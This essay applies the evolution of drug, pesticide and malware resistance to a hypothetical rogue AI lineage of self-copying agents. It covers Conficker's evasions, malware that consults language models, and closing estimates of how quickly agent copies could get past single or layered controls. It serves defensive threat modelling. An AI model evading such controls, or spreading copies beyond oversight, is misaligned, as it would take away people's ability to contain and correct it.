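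Resistance takes much longer to arise if it needs several changes at once. By the same arithmetic, two particular changes would arise together in a single infection about once every seven months, and three about once every 92,000 years. Two changes arise together far sooner if viruses with only one of them can survive in the meantime. If each change alone puts a virus at a 1 per cent disadvantage, viruses with both arise about once a day.

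Modern HIV treatment combines drugs so that the virus needs several mutations to become resistant. *More effective drugs lead to harder selective sweeps* (Feder, Rhee and colleagues, 2016) describes how resistance went from rapid and predictable in all patients to slow or absent.

### A giant dish of antibiotics

Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, tested how much intermediate steps matter, using a jelly-filled dish 120 centimetres long and 60 wide, divided into bands. The outermost bands contained no antibiotic. Moving inwards, the bands contained 3, 30, 300 and finally 3,000 times the dose of trimethoprim that normally stops *E. coli*.

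The bacteria swam inwards from the edges until the antibiotic, trimethoprim, stopped them. Eventually a mutant appeared that could grow in the next band, and its descendants spread to the following boundary, where the process repeated. They reached the highest dose in ten days. With ciprofloxacin, the bacteria took 12 days to reach a band with 20,000 times the normally effective dose. Bacteria sampled from the final bands had become about 10,000 times as resistant to trimethoprim and 100,000 times as resistant to ciprofloxacin.

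In a second version, Baym and colleagues put the highest dose right next to the antibiotic-free band, and the bacteria never adapted to it. The bacteria adapted to the highest dose when there was one band of moderate strength in between, although an intermediate band that was too strong slowed them down. Like the milder filter in the earlier example, the moderate band gave partly resistant mutants room to multiply. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* describes a similar dish with a third antibiotic, which the bacteria crossed within nine days.

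A higher mutation rate did little to speed up the bacteria's adaptation. At least six times, a lineage in the trimethoprim experiments acquired a fault in the gene that proofreads copied DNA. These lineages had more than 60 mutations each, compared with fewer than 12 in the others, but reached the top dose at about the same time. Most of their extra mutations seem to have been useless.

Some of the most resistant mutants arose behind the advancing edge of the bacteria, where their relatives had already used up the food, and could not get past. When the researchers moved several of them ahead of the edge, the mutants grew at doses that stopped the bacteria leading the advance. If an AI lineage spreads only through local networks, its best variants might likewise be stuck among machines that other copies already occupy.

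Outside the laboratory, resistance to these types of antibiotic took much longer to appear. Stennett and colleagues give six years for trimethoprim's class and three for ciprofloxacin's. Bacteria can evidently evolve strong resistance in under two weeks when a large population is exposed to rising doses, so much of the delay in medicine was probably the time it took for a suitable population to be exposed for long enough and for somebody to notice the resistance.

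### Why some took weeks and others decades

According to *Systems mapping of HIV-1 infection*, whether resistant virus exists before treatment depends on the number of mutations required, the mutation rate, how well each mutant reproduces and the number of infected cells. For the other cases in the table, it also matters how widely people used the chemical and whether the target could acquire genes from other species.

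Population size helps to explain why HIV becomes resistant so quickly, but it does not explain the differences among the bacteria. *Staphylococcus aureus* took four years to resist penicillin and less than one to resist methicillin, though it was presumably about as numerous in 1960 as in 1941. Group A streptococcus infects hundreds of millions of people a year and has not become resistant to penicillin.

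Resistance tends to appear sooner when it requires fewer genetic changes. HIV needs only one to resist nevirapine, and the gap between the drug's introduction and resistance was two weeks. For phenazines, which probably attack bacteria in several ways at once, according to Stennett and colleagues, the gap was 52 years. Tyrothricin, an antibiotic for skin infections, damages both DNA and cell membranes, and no resistance to it has been reported in patients since 1941.

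Vancomycin is harder for bacteria to resist because it binds to part of the cell wall that no single gene encodes. It also works from outside the cell, so bacteria cannot resist it by keeping it out. Resistant bacteria needed a set of genes for building the wall differently, which they got from microbes that produce such antibiotics and have to protect themselves from them.

Among the bacterial cases, resistance to methicillin appeared fastest because some bacteria already had the gene for it. Genetic evidence suggests that *Staphylococcus aureus* acquired this gene in the 1940s, more than a decade before the drug existed. Medical use of methicillin was then enough to make the resistant strains spread. Resistance to vancomycin took longer because the genes were in other microbes, and the bacteria that infect patients first had to acquire them. Those genes existed 30,000 years ago, but doctors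 used vancomycin for 29 years before anyone found resistance in patients.

Gene exchange helps a bacterium only once the right genes arrive, and the timing of a rare transfer is hard to predict, so its effect is irregular. HIV, by contrast, did not need genes from another species to resist nevirapine.

Heavier use of a drug gives microbes more chances to evolve resistance. Sulfones lasted 20 years partly because doctors used them mainly for leprosy, and hospitals used relatively little vancomycin until methicillin-resistant infections became common in the 1980s. But use alone doesn't reliably predict how soon resistance will appear. Resistance to ceftazidime-avibactam appeared in the drug's first year, before many patients could have taken it. Oseltamivir-resistant H1N1 first attracted attention in Norway, where doctors rarely prescribed oseltamivir.

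For the cases in the table, the best predictors of how soon resistance appeared are the number of changes required and whether the target population already has them. This is partly hindsight, since researchers often learn how many changes an organism needs only by studying one that has become resistant. In 1997, scientists at Monsanto, which made glyphosate, argued that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance to it because engineering resistant crops had been so complex. Ryegrass in Australia had already evolved resistance, and dozens of other weed species later did too.

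### From calendar time to AI generations

The gaps look very different when measured in generations. The next table converts five of them to generations and shows how long that many would take at the worm's pace of 33 hours each. HIV's generation time of about 1.8 days comes from *Turning up the volume on mutational pressure*. The other conversions assume ten generations a year for the insects, one for ryegrass and 2,400 for bacteria, the rate in Lenski's laboratory. Bacteria in patients probably multiply more slowly.

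| Case | Calendar time | Generations | Same number at 33 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV and nevirapine | 2 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 | 11 to 21 days |
| Houseflies and DDT | 2 years | about 20 | 28 days |
| Ryegrass and glyphosate | 22 years | about 22 | 30 days |
| Fall armyworm and Bt maize | 3 years | about 30 | 41 days |
| Bacteria and vancomycin | 29 years | up to 70,000 | up to 260 years |

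Ryegrass seems slow in calendar time but took about as many generations as the houseflies. The last column ranges from 11 days to more than two centuries, so neither the calendar times nor their equivalents in generations can be used as a forecast for a rogue AI lineage.

HIV is a useful comparison because its generation time is close to the worm's, but HIV has far more chances to change. It infects about 180 million cells per generation, 1,800 times the number of copies in a lineage of 100,000. If copying errors produced a particular useful variant at HIV's rate, a lineage of 100,000 copies would get one about every two days, and a lineage of 1,000 would get one about every seven months.

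The factors behind the biological cases also apply to AI lineages, though their relative importance differs. A countermeasure should last longer if evading it requires several changes that are useless on their own. It should fail sooner if some copies can already evade it, or if copies can download what they need to do so, as bacteria acquire genes. Deploying a countermeasure widely would remove more copies but also expose more of them to selection.

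The largest difference is that an AI agent could make two edits at once if it knew which ones it needed, while *E. coli* depended on chance for its mutations. If the agent did not know, and neither edit helped alone, it would face much the same problem as the bacteria.

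## How quickly has malware adapted to its defenders?

Unlike bacteria, malware has authors, who can change several things at once if they know what to change. In the cases below, they took between a few days and ten months to recover from countermeasures. People made nearly all of the useful changes, so the history of malware mainly shows how quickly human developers work under pressure. Some worms have spread around the world in minutes without changing.

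### Fast spread, no adaptation

Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in 2001, could spread much faster than it changed. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown) reports that the first version appeared on 12 July and spread slowly because a mistake made every copy attack the same list of addresses. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes. Somebody had taken a week to correct the mistake, and in a week a population growing at that rate could double 272 times if nothing limited its growth.

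Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003, was faster still. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one copy would take about two minutes and 20 seconds to become 75,000, roughly the number of infected machines the researchers counted. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies were competing for network capacity. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines.

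Neither worm could adapt, because every copy carried the same fixed code and had no way to alter it, but neither needed to adapt to spread. Microsoft had released a patch for Slammer's flaw about six months before the worm appeared, but many owners had not installed it. Many sites began filtering the worm's traffic within an hour, but Moore and colleagues found that by then it had already infected almost every machine it could.

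Code Red's first large outbreak ended at midnight because its author had programmed it to stop spreading then. When it started again on 1 August, it infected about 275,000 machines in a day, 23 per cent fewer than before. Moore and colleagues think patching explains the difference. But only 32 per cent of the machines infected in July had been patched when the second outbreak began, and the share rose to 64 per cent afterwards.

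### Conficker's five versions

Conficker's author kept responding to defenders after the Windows worm appeared in November 2008. Every day, each infected machine generated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for new instructions. The author could reach the machines by registering any one of these names. Researchers worked out how to predict the list, so they could register or block the names first.

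The table combines two accounts of the contest. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) is based on interviews with 15 of the defenders. Piscitello's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010) gives a chronology from ICANN, which coordinates internet names. They disagree on some dates and version labels, and the table uses the Rendon Group's labels.

| Date | Defenders | Conficker's author |
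|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2008 | Microsoft releases a patch. | |
| 21 November | | Version A uses 250 names a day under five domain endings, such as .com. |
| 29 December | | Version B also spreads on USB drives and uses eight endings. |
| 28 January 2009 | A researcher whose company has been paying to register the names asks ICANN for help. | |
| 12 February | Microsoft announces an alliance and a $250,000 reward. | |
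| 16–20 February | | Version B++ can receive updates without the domain names. |
| Late February to 4 March | | Version C lets infected machines update one another. From 1 April it will also generate 50,000 names a day under 110 endings. |
| 7 April | | Version E installs fake anti-virus software and a program for sending spam. |

The author released five versions in 137 days, or one every 34 days on average. That is shorter than the 43 days organisations recently took to finish fixing a flaw that attackers were using. Within 20 days of the alliance going public, the author had released two versions that got around the alliance's main method. The author may have started on them earlier, though, since defenders had been registering names for at least two weeks before the announcement.

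The defenders took 83 days from the first version to announce their alliance, but moved much faster once they had a deadline. Version C gave them less than three weeks to arrange blocks with registries in more than 100 countries, and they blocked most of the domain names they needed to. A few gaps would not have been disastrous, because each machine tried only 500 of each day's 50,000 names, so one missed name would have reached about 1 per cent of machines. Some defenders suspected that the huge list was a distraction from the updates that machines could pass to one another.

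The blocks partly worked. Nearly a million machines still received version C, but millions more stayed on versions A and B, out of the author's reach. The Rendon Group reports that almost everyone interviewed considered this a success, but that the defenders saw not cleaning the machines as their biggest failure. Version C was the most elaborate, but it fell from more than a million internet addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December, while A and B held steady. According to *Post-mortem of a Zombie*, nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders took over the domains, although the attackers had abandoned the botnet.

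### Botnets that came back

In November 2008, Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam, lost its control servers when their hosting company went offline. The security firm FireEye then registered the domain names that the botnet's operators could have used to regain control. This worked for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford it and the operators regained control. They apparently did not have to write anything new, because the infected machines were already programmed to contact those domains.

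TrickBot lost most of its core servers in a takedown in October 2020, but it survived because its operators replaced what they had lost. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021), at the security company Check Point, ranked it as the most widespread malware in May, June and September 2021, and counted more than 140,000 victims in the 11 months after the takedown.

TrickBot then helped bring back Emotet. Police had seized Emotet's servers in January 2021 and, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021), arrested two people. On 25 April they used the seized servers to uninstall the malware from infected machines. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) describes how Emotet's operators started again in November by installing new copies on machines that TrickBot already controlled. In *Emotet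 Returns*, Duncan (2021) reports seeing new Emotet emails on 15 November.

Police uninstalled nearly the whole Emotet population, and people then started a new one. No variant had evolved to withstand the uninstall. The case resembles Cadotte's model of two lineages that sustain each other, in which removing one is not enough if the other can restore it.

A more recent takedown disrupted its target for even less time. In May 2025 Microsoft and several police forces seized or blocked about 2,300 domains used by Lumma, a program that steals passwords and other data. The security company Trend Micro reported in July that the number of accounts Lumma targeted had returned to near its usual level.

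The table converts these intervals into generations at 33 hours each, the rate of Guan and colleagues' worm.

| Malware | Countermeasure | What followed | Interval | Generations at 33 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Public alliance to block names | Version B++ | 4 to 8 days | 3 to 6 |
| Srizbi | Names registered in advance | Operators regain control | about 2 weeks | 10 |
| Conficker | Public alliance to block names | Version C | up to 20 days | up to 15 |
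| Lumma | Domains seized | Activity near normal | 1 to 2 months | 22 to 44 |
| TrickBot | Core servers removed | First place in Check Point's ranking | about 7 months | 150 |
| Emotet | Servers seized | New emails | nearly 10 months | 210 |

Conficker's intervals come closest to measuring how fast a capable developer can redesign malware. The longer intervals also include the time operators needed to rebuild a business, and perhaps to decide whether doing so was worth the risk of arrest, so they are a poor guide to the fastest possible response.

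### When other people inherit the code

When the creator of malware publishes its source code, anyone can continue developing it. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) reports that Mirai, a botnet of cameras and home routers, appeared in August 2016 and controlled 200,000 to 300,000 devices at its peak. Mirai broke into devices by trying factory-set passwords, so changing the password protected a device. One of Mirai's creators posted its source code at the end of September.

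By late November, somebody had built a version of Mirai that exploited a software flaw instead, and its attacks disrupted the connections of about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. That took about two months, or 42 generations at the worm's pace. Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty the following year, but others were already developing their own versions. Researchers have since followed Mirai's variants over six years and studied how they compete for a limited supply of devices.

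### A botnet without an author

Mozi, another botnet of household devices, shows what can happen when nobody keeps developing the malware. It appeared in 2019, and each infected device stored the program and passed it on, so defenders had no central server to seize. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its makers or the Chinese authorities, sent an update that replaced Mozi with a program that did nothing. Observers widely described this as a complete takedown.

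Mohammed and colleagues still found about 12,500 devices a day infected with Mozi in 2025, not far below the 17,000 or so that earlier researchers counted in 2022. The devices passed on the same five variants and five sets of instructions throughout the study, and the newest flaw Mozi exploited dated from 2022. Mozi had lasted about two years without a maintainer or any sign of adaptation.

Infections lasted about two days on average, with a median of ten hours, so the population must have replaced itself dozens of times during the ten-month study. In September 2025, infections in one Pakistani network jumped from four to 1,014, but the researchers suspect that people had connected more old, vulnerable devices. Mozi did not have to change because its surroundings had hardly changed. For a rogue AI lineage, neglect of cheap devices could similarly matter more than fast adaptation.

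### New files with the same functions

Malware can also appear to change much faster than it does. A polymorphic engine is a part of a program that changes how each copy looks, so anti-virus software looking for a known file will miss it. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) report in *Darwin Inside the Machines* that more than 700,000 new malicious programs were created in 2007. As far as they knew, people had designed all of them, and disguised versions still did exactly what their ancestors did.

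These changes help a copy get past a filter that recognises files, but not one that recognises behaviour, which stops every version at once. Counts of new malware files therefore greatly overstate how much defenders have to respond to. When Mohammed and colleagues unpacked 347 Mozi files and compared the text inside them, they found only the five variants.

### Variants that nobody wrote

Malware has occasionally changed by accident. The best examples are the macro viruses of the 1990s, which were stored in macros, the small programs that Microsoft Word keeps in documents. An error in Word corrupted some viruses as they copied themselves, creating thousands of variants. *Mushy Mutating Macros* attributes virtually all of the more than 70 variants of one virus, NPAD, to simple corruption. About half of NPAD's 100 lines of code rarely ran, so damage there often didn't affect its spread.

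Bontchev's *Macro Virus Identification Problems* gives further reasons why these viruses survived damage. Word could often skip a line it could not interpret, and many virus writers had pasted the copying instructions into several macros, so a virus could lose one of those macros and still spread.

Bontchev also describes a virus called Rapi that failed to copy some of its macros when a user saved a document in a particular way. The reduced virus soon lost more of them, then settled into a third form that could still spread. In another case, anti-virus software created a new variant of a virus called Dzt. Some programs mistook Dzt for an older virus on the same machine and deleted only one of its two macros, and the remaining macro could spread by itself.

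Iliopoulos and colleagues report that random corruption changed a nonessential part of the code of CIH, a Windows virus. The altered copy could still reproduce, and most anti-virus programs no longer recognised it. This case meets all three conditions for natural selection, since the copies differed, passed on the difference and probably survived at different rates because of it. The change made CIH harder to recognise but did not give it a new ability.

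Random changes are unlikely to give malware new abilities because most of them break ordinary machine code. Iliopoulos and colleagues say that programs for common PC processors tolerate changes to only a fraction of a per cent of their code, whereas researchers design digital organisms to tolerate from several per cent to tens of per cent. Suppose that one random change in 200 leaves an ordinary program working, compared with one in five for a digital organism. After three changes, the ordinary program would still work one time in eight million and the digital organism one time in 125.

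They nevertheless warned that malware built from interchangeable pieces of working code might evolve quickly. *E. coli* took about 31,500 generations to evolve citrate use, and they expected computer viruses to pass through as many within weeks. This seems far too fast for a virus that has already infected every machine it can reach, because new copies can then start only as old ones disappear. At Mozi's average of two days per infection, 31,500 generations would take about 175 years.

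### Malware that consults a language model

A language model can make changes that are much more likely to work than random ones. In November 2025, Google's threat researchers described the first malware they had seen using a language model while it ran. An experimental program called PROMPTFLUX prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code. It did not yet seem able to break into a victim's network, and Google disabled accounts and other resources linked to it. Russian state hackers used another program, PROMPTSTEAL, against targets in Ukraine. It prompted an open-weight Qwen model to generate commands for collecting information.

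In February 2026 the security company ESET reported Android malware that used Gemini to cope with the screen layouts of different phones, though it may have been only a demonstration. Malware that uses a language model merely to rewrite code that does the same thing resembles polymorphic malware. Using the model to work out what to do on a particular machine is a bigger change, because a fixed program can handle only the situations its author foresaw.

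All three programs depended on a model run by a provider, which could cut them off. The worm built by Guan and colleagues carried its own open-weight model, so no provider could do this. If a copy can do some of its author's work, the 20 days that Conficker's author needed may no longer be a good estimate of the time defenders have. A copy could write new code in minutes, although it would still have to find out whether the code worked.

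### When removal lasted

Defenders have permanently cut operators off from at least two large botnets. Conficker's operators lost control after defenders had blocked its domain names for years. In June 2014, police and researchers took over GameOver Zeus, a botnet with no central server that had infected about 200,000 machines at its peak. Somebody released a simplified version within weeks, but the operators never regained the original. Srizbi, TrickBot, Emotet and Lumma all came back after defenders disrupted them. These cases are not a fair sample, since a botnet that returns attracts more attention than one that disappears.

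In both successes, defenders took and kept control of the channel through which infected machines received instructions. FireEye had used much the same method against Srizbi as others later used against Conficker, but it ran out of money after two weeks, so technique alone does not explain the difference in outcome. Conficker's defenders faced the same problem at first, and Piscitello says that they considered paying for each name "fundamentally unsustainable". They could continue because the domain registry operators agreed to block the names themselves.

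Cutting Conficker off from its author worked because the worm could do little new harm on its own. A rogue AI lineage would have no outside operator to cut off, so defenders would have to remove the copies, which they never finished doing with Conficker or Mozi.

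## What has slowed or reversed the evolution of resistance?

If defenders cannot remove every copy, they need to keep the survivors from becoming harder to remove. Doctors and farmers have worked on the same problem since the 1940s. Their most successful method has been to use several unrelated treatments at once. In an early tuberculosis trial, this cut the share of patients with resistant bacteria from 70 per cent to at most 9 per cent. Farmers have also delayed resistance by growing ordinary plants near ones toxic to insects, but this depends on the insects mating, so it does not apply to copied software. Withdrawing a treatment and waiting for resistance to fade often fails.

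### Why three drugs work better than one

Suppose one microbe in a million resists each of three drugs, and the three kinds of resistance need unrelated changes. Then one microbe in 10¹² resists any given pair of drugs, and one in 10¹⁸ resists all three. A patient with severe tuberculosis may carry 10 billion bacteria. About 10,000 of them would resist any given drug, but the chance that even one resisted all three would be 1 in 100 million.

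*Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017) describes how doctors learned that combining drugs limits resistance. Britain's Medical Research Council found that 70 per cent of patients who took only streptomycin had resistant bacteria after 120 days, compared with at most 9 per cent of those who also took para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS). Resistance to isoniazid, a later drug, also arose in 70 per cent of cases when patients took it alone. Isoniazid, streptomycin and PAS together became the first treatment that doctors considered a cure, with relapse rates as low as 4 per cent.

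HIV treatment followed a similar course. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* (Feder, Harper and colleagues, 2021) reports that nearly everyone who took the first HIV drugs had resistant virus within six months. Three-drug combinations, introduced in 1995, turned a fatal infection into a chronic one.

Combinations do not work equally well against everything. Huijben, Boampong and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from oncology*, note that mixtures of cancer drugs typically do only slightly better than single drugs, perhaps because the large human genome gives tumour cells more ways to adapt. They also report weak evidence for using treatments in rotation. A three-year study of mosquito control in Mexico found that rotating insecticides was not much better than using one, and a study of seven European intensive care units found no difference between rotating antibiotics and using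 different ones side by side. (Alternating two controls can even help a population grow, as in Cadotte's example.)

### How resistance gets past a combination

The multiplication assumes that each change is useless without the others, which is false if one change defeats several drugs (cross-resistance). If a single change defeated two of the three drugs in the example, one microbe in 10¹² would resist all three, a million times as many as before. Doctors therefore choose HIV drugs so that a mutation that defeats one does not also defeat the others, as *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* explains. Combinations suit tuberculosis because its bacteria have no plasmids and nobody has seen them acquire resistance from other bacteria, according to *The within-host evolution of antimicrobial resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis* (Castro, Borrell and Gagneux,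 2020).

Changes can also accumulate before treatment begins. *Spontaneous Emergence of Multiple Drug Resistance in Tuberculosis before and during Therapy* (Colijn, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) showed how this happens with isoniazid and rifampicin, the two main tuberculosis drugs. As an infection grows from a few bacteria to billions, those that become resistant to isoniazid keep multiplying, and by diagnosis a patient has about 5,000 of them on average. Multiplying the mutation rates for the two drugs, which gives a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁶ per cell division, is therefore misleading. If each of the 5,000 had just one chance of 3.3 in a billion to become resistant to rifampicin as well, the chance that a patient has a doubly resistant bacterium would already be 1 in 60,000. The full model, which also counts bacteria that died, gives a chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, compared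 with earlier estimates of about 1 in 10 million.

Even that is far too low to explain what happens in clinics. *Insights into the processes that drive the evolution of drug resistance* (Nguyen, Contamin and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which 62 of 1,671 patients, or 3.7 per cent, developed resistant tuberculosis during standard treatment. In nearly half of these cases, the bacteria were resistant to only one drug, so the other drugs should have stopped them from spreading. That study, *Later emergence of acquired drug resistance and its effect on treatment outcome*, found that cases arising in the first two months mostly involved resistance to one or two drugs, while most of the few later cases involved resistance to three or four, so resistance seems to have built up in steps.

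Uneven exposure to the drugs in a combination lets resistance evolve one drug at a time. Feder and colleagues re-examined a trial in which 327 people with HIV took lamivudine, stavudine and nelfinavir. Within two years, 79 of them had resistant virus. Of these, 35 had resistance to a single drug, which was lamivudine in every case. Stavudine and nelfinavir wear off within a day and reach the brain poorly, so lamivudine can be left acting alone after a missed dose or in parts of the body the other two don't reach well. Resistance to lamivudine, the longest-lasting of the three, evolved first because it was most often the only drug acting on the virus.

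Improving the drugs taken with lamivudine is therefore the way to protect it. When patients took a drug that lasts longer and reaches more of the body instead of nelfinavir, 19 of 326 developed resistance, or 6 per cent, compared with 24 per cent on nelfinavir. It is less clear whether missed doses or poorly reached parts of the body matter more. Feder and colleagues simulated 1,500 patients under each explanation. In the missed-dose model, resistance almost always appeared in the first year, whereas real patients remain at risk after five years or more. The model with poorly reached parts of the body reproduced this lasting risk, but only for lamivudine.

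Deliberately adding drugs one at a time creates the same opening for resistance. Huffman (1998), in *Sequential vs. Simultaneous Antiretroviral HIV Therapy*, summarises a trial in which 97 patients began with one, two or three drugs. All were later offered the full set, so the groups differed only in the order. After 100 weeks, the amount of virus was below 500 copies per millilitre in 78 per cent of those who had started all three together. *Simultaneous or sequential therapy for HIV* reports the same result for 45 per cent of those who started with one drug and 30 per cent of those who started with two.

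### Refuges for insects

Farmers use a different method for Bt crops, such as the insect-killing maize mentioned earlier. Insects inherit one copy of each gene from each parent. Resistance is recessive if an insect needs two resistant copies to survive. If one copy in 1,000 is resistant, about one insect in 500 has one resistant copy, and one in a million has two.

The crop has to produce a high dose of toxin, enough to kill insects with one copy of the resistance gene, so that only the one in a million with two copies survive. Farmers also plant a refuge of non-toxic plants nearby, where ordinary insects thrive. The few resistant survivors almost always mate with insects from the refuge, because there are hardly any other survivors on the crop. Their offspring inherit one copy each, and the toxic crop kills them.

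Refuges can greatly slow resistance when insects need two resistant copies of a gene to survive outside them. Without refuges, all the survivors and their offspring would have two resistant copies. If a tenth of insects hatch in refuges and the survivors mate at random, resistant copies take about 118 generations to rise from one in 1,000 to half the total. This is nearly 24 years for the pink bollworm, a cotton pest with five generations a year in Arizona. If one resistant copy were enough for survival, the same rise would take four generations.

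Results in the field have been mixed. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (Tabashnik et al., 2023) reviews 73 cases, each covering one pest's response to one toxin in one country. Resistance had made the crop less effective in 26 cases, up from three in 2005. Another 17 showed early signs of resistance, and 30 showed no loss of susceptibility. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, 2025) reports reduced effectiveness in 30 of 80 cases.

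The pink bollworm provides the clearest comparison. In India, where refuges were scarce, it became resistant to two-toxin Bt cotton in less than ten years. In China, resistance to one toxin rose while refuges were scarce and fell when they became more common, one of the few cases in which resistance has fallen while farmers kept using the treatment. In the United States, the pest never became resistant. Farmers there used refuges for ten years, then combined Bt cotton with the release of 11.4 billion sterile moths, and the government declared the pest eradicated in 2018.

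Countries differ in many ways, and Huijben and colleagues note that nobody has tested refuges in a randomised field experiment lasting several years. The conditions that refuges depend on also often fail. In *Dominant Inheritance of Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Corn in Busseola fusca*, Campagne, Kruger and colleagues (2013) found that one copy of a resistance gene was enough to make an African maize pest resistant. Tabashnik and colleagues say that large enough refuges can make up for some unfavourable conditions.

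Combining two toxins works best when the pest is still susceptible to both. Australia replaced its one-toxin cotton with a two-toxin version in 2004, while its bollworms were susceptible to both toxins, and they remained so more than a decade later. In the United States, a related species already resisted the first toxin when two-toxin cotton arrived in 2003. Farmers also kept growing one-toxin cotton for eight more years, and the insect now resists both toxins. Australia also had much larger refuges, which may explain part of the difference. *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* (2025) reports a similar problem in maize. Adding a new way of killing rootworms to toxins they already resisted gave weaker protection, although resistance to the old toxins did not seem to protect the rootworms strongly against the new method.

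This dilution has no equivalent in software. A copy of an AI agent does not need a mate to reproduce, so ordinary copies nearby cannot weaken any working instructions it inherits for evading a control. If copies exchange notes, mixing would spread resistance, because ordinary copies could learn to evade the control too. Ordinary copies could still hold back resistant ones by competing with them. Such competition is also the issue in a long dispute about drug doses.

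### Should doctors hit hard or hold back?

Doctors traditionally tried to kill an infection as fast as possible, before it could become resistant. In 2011, Andrew Read, Troy Day and Silvie Huijben argued that this practice lacked good evidence and could backfire. Huijben, Bell and colleagues (2013) explained in *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens* that a high dose leaves fewer ordinary microbes to mutate, but also removes the competitors of any microbe that is already resistant.

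In *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, Day and Read (2016) modelled the two effects together. As the dose rises, the risk of resistance usually rises to a peak and then falls. The worst dose is therefore somewhere in the middle, and the best is either the lowest dose that keeps the patient well or the highest the patient can tolerate. This may explain why advocates of high doses and advocates of low doses can both point to good results.

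The tuberculosis trials are evidence for using high doses. Five grams of PAS a day was enough to treat the disease, but 41 per cent of patients who took that dose with streptomycin had streptomycin-resistant bacteria after five months. Among patients who took 20 grams, only 7 per cent did.

Evidence from cancer suggests that less aggressive treatment can slow the evolution of resistance. In adaptive therapy, doctors adjust treatment to keep a tumour at a tolerable size instead of trying to destroy it. Jingsong Zhang and colleagues reported a trial of this approach for advanced prostate cancer in 2022. They stopped the drug abiraterone when a blood marker had fallen by half and resumed it when the marker returned to its starting level. The cancer took a median of 33.5 months to progress in 17 patients, compared with 14.3 months in 16 similar patients on continuous treatment. The groups were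 small and not randomly assigned, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

Hansen, Woods and Read (2017), in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, calculated that containment can more than double the time until treatment fails, but only in some situations. This can happen even if resistant cells grow as well as ordinary ones. The choice between containment and fast killing seems to depend mostly on whether resistant cells already exist. Fast killing can prevent them from arising if there are none, but if there are many, it mainly gives them room to grow by killing the others.

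Treatment may also increase the supply of resistant variants. In *Drug-induced resistance evolution necessitates less aggressive treatment* (2021), Kuosmanen, Cairns and colleagues modelled drugs that raise the mutation rate and found that an intermediate dose gave the best chance of a cure. However, Castro and colleagues describe an experiment in which low doses of an antibiotic made *E. coli* mutate faster but killed so many bacteria that the population may have ended up less varied.

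### What resistance costs

Resistance often makes a microbe reproduce more slowly when the drug is absent. Melnyk, Wong and Kassen (2014), in *The fitness costs of antibiotic resistance mutations*, combined many measurements and found that single resistance mutations generally slowed reproduction, though for some species and types of drug there was no slowing on average. For nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic for bladder infections, *Insights into durability against resistance from the antibiotic nitrofurantoin* cites one study in which resistance reduced growth by an average of 6 per cent and another that found reductions of 2 to 10 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Vogwill and MacLean (2014), in *The genetic basis of the fitness costs of antimicrobial resistance*, report that resistance genes acquired on plasmids slow reproduction less on average than mutations do, but that the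 slowing increases with the number of drugs the genes resist.

If resistance reduces reproduction by a fraction c, the ratio of resistant to ordinary microbes is multiplied by 1 − c each generation after the drug is withdrawn. The table shows how long resistance would take to fall from 99 per cent of the population to 1 per cent. The last column uses the 33-hour generation time of the worm in Guan and colleagues' study.

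| Cost per generation | Generations | Time at 33 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 87 | 4 months |
| 6 per cent | 149 | 7 months |
| 2 per cent | 455 | 1.7 years |
| None | never | never |

Even after that, one member in 100 would still be resistant if the treatment returned.

Resistance often lasts much longer than the table suggests because of compensatory evolution, in which later mutations remove the disadvantage of resistance without removing the resistance itself. Bruce Levin and colleagues showed this in 1997 with streptomycin-resistant *E. coli*. Bacteria that evolved without the drug stayed resistant and acquired other mutations that made them grow faster. When the researchers put the drug-sensitive version of the gene back into these bacteria, they grew 4 to 30 per cent worse per generation than those that had stayed resistant. The other mutations had made resistance an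 advantage even without the drug, so selection would now act against a return to drug sensitivity.

A year later Björkman, Hughes and Andersson found much the same in *Salmonella*. Six of seven resistant strains had lost their ability to cause disease in mice. They soon regained it, usually through compensatory mutations and less often by becoming susceptible again. One reason is that many mutations can repair the damage but often only one can undo the original mutation, so a repair is likely to come first.

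### Layered controls against a lineage

Combination therapy suggests that defenders should use several independent controls at once. Suppose one copy in a million produces a variant that evades any given control, and a lineage has 100,000 copies. One such variant arises about every ten generations. If defenders release three controls one after another and the lineage recovers its size each time, the variants it needs arise in about 30 generations, or 41 days at the worm's pace, not counting the time they take to spread. If defenders release all three together and evading only one or two gives no advantage, a variant that evades all three would take about 10¹³ generations to arise, or 38 billion years.

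That calculation assumes blind variation. The controls would barely delay an agent that already knew which changes to make, but an agent might have to find those changes by trial and error. Suppose it has 300 possible changes to try against each control, only one of which works. If it can tell which control stopped it, it needs at most 900 tests. If it learns only whether it got past all three, it may need 27 million (300³).

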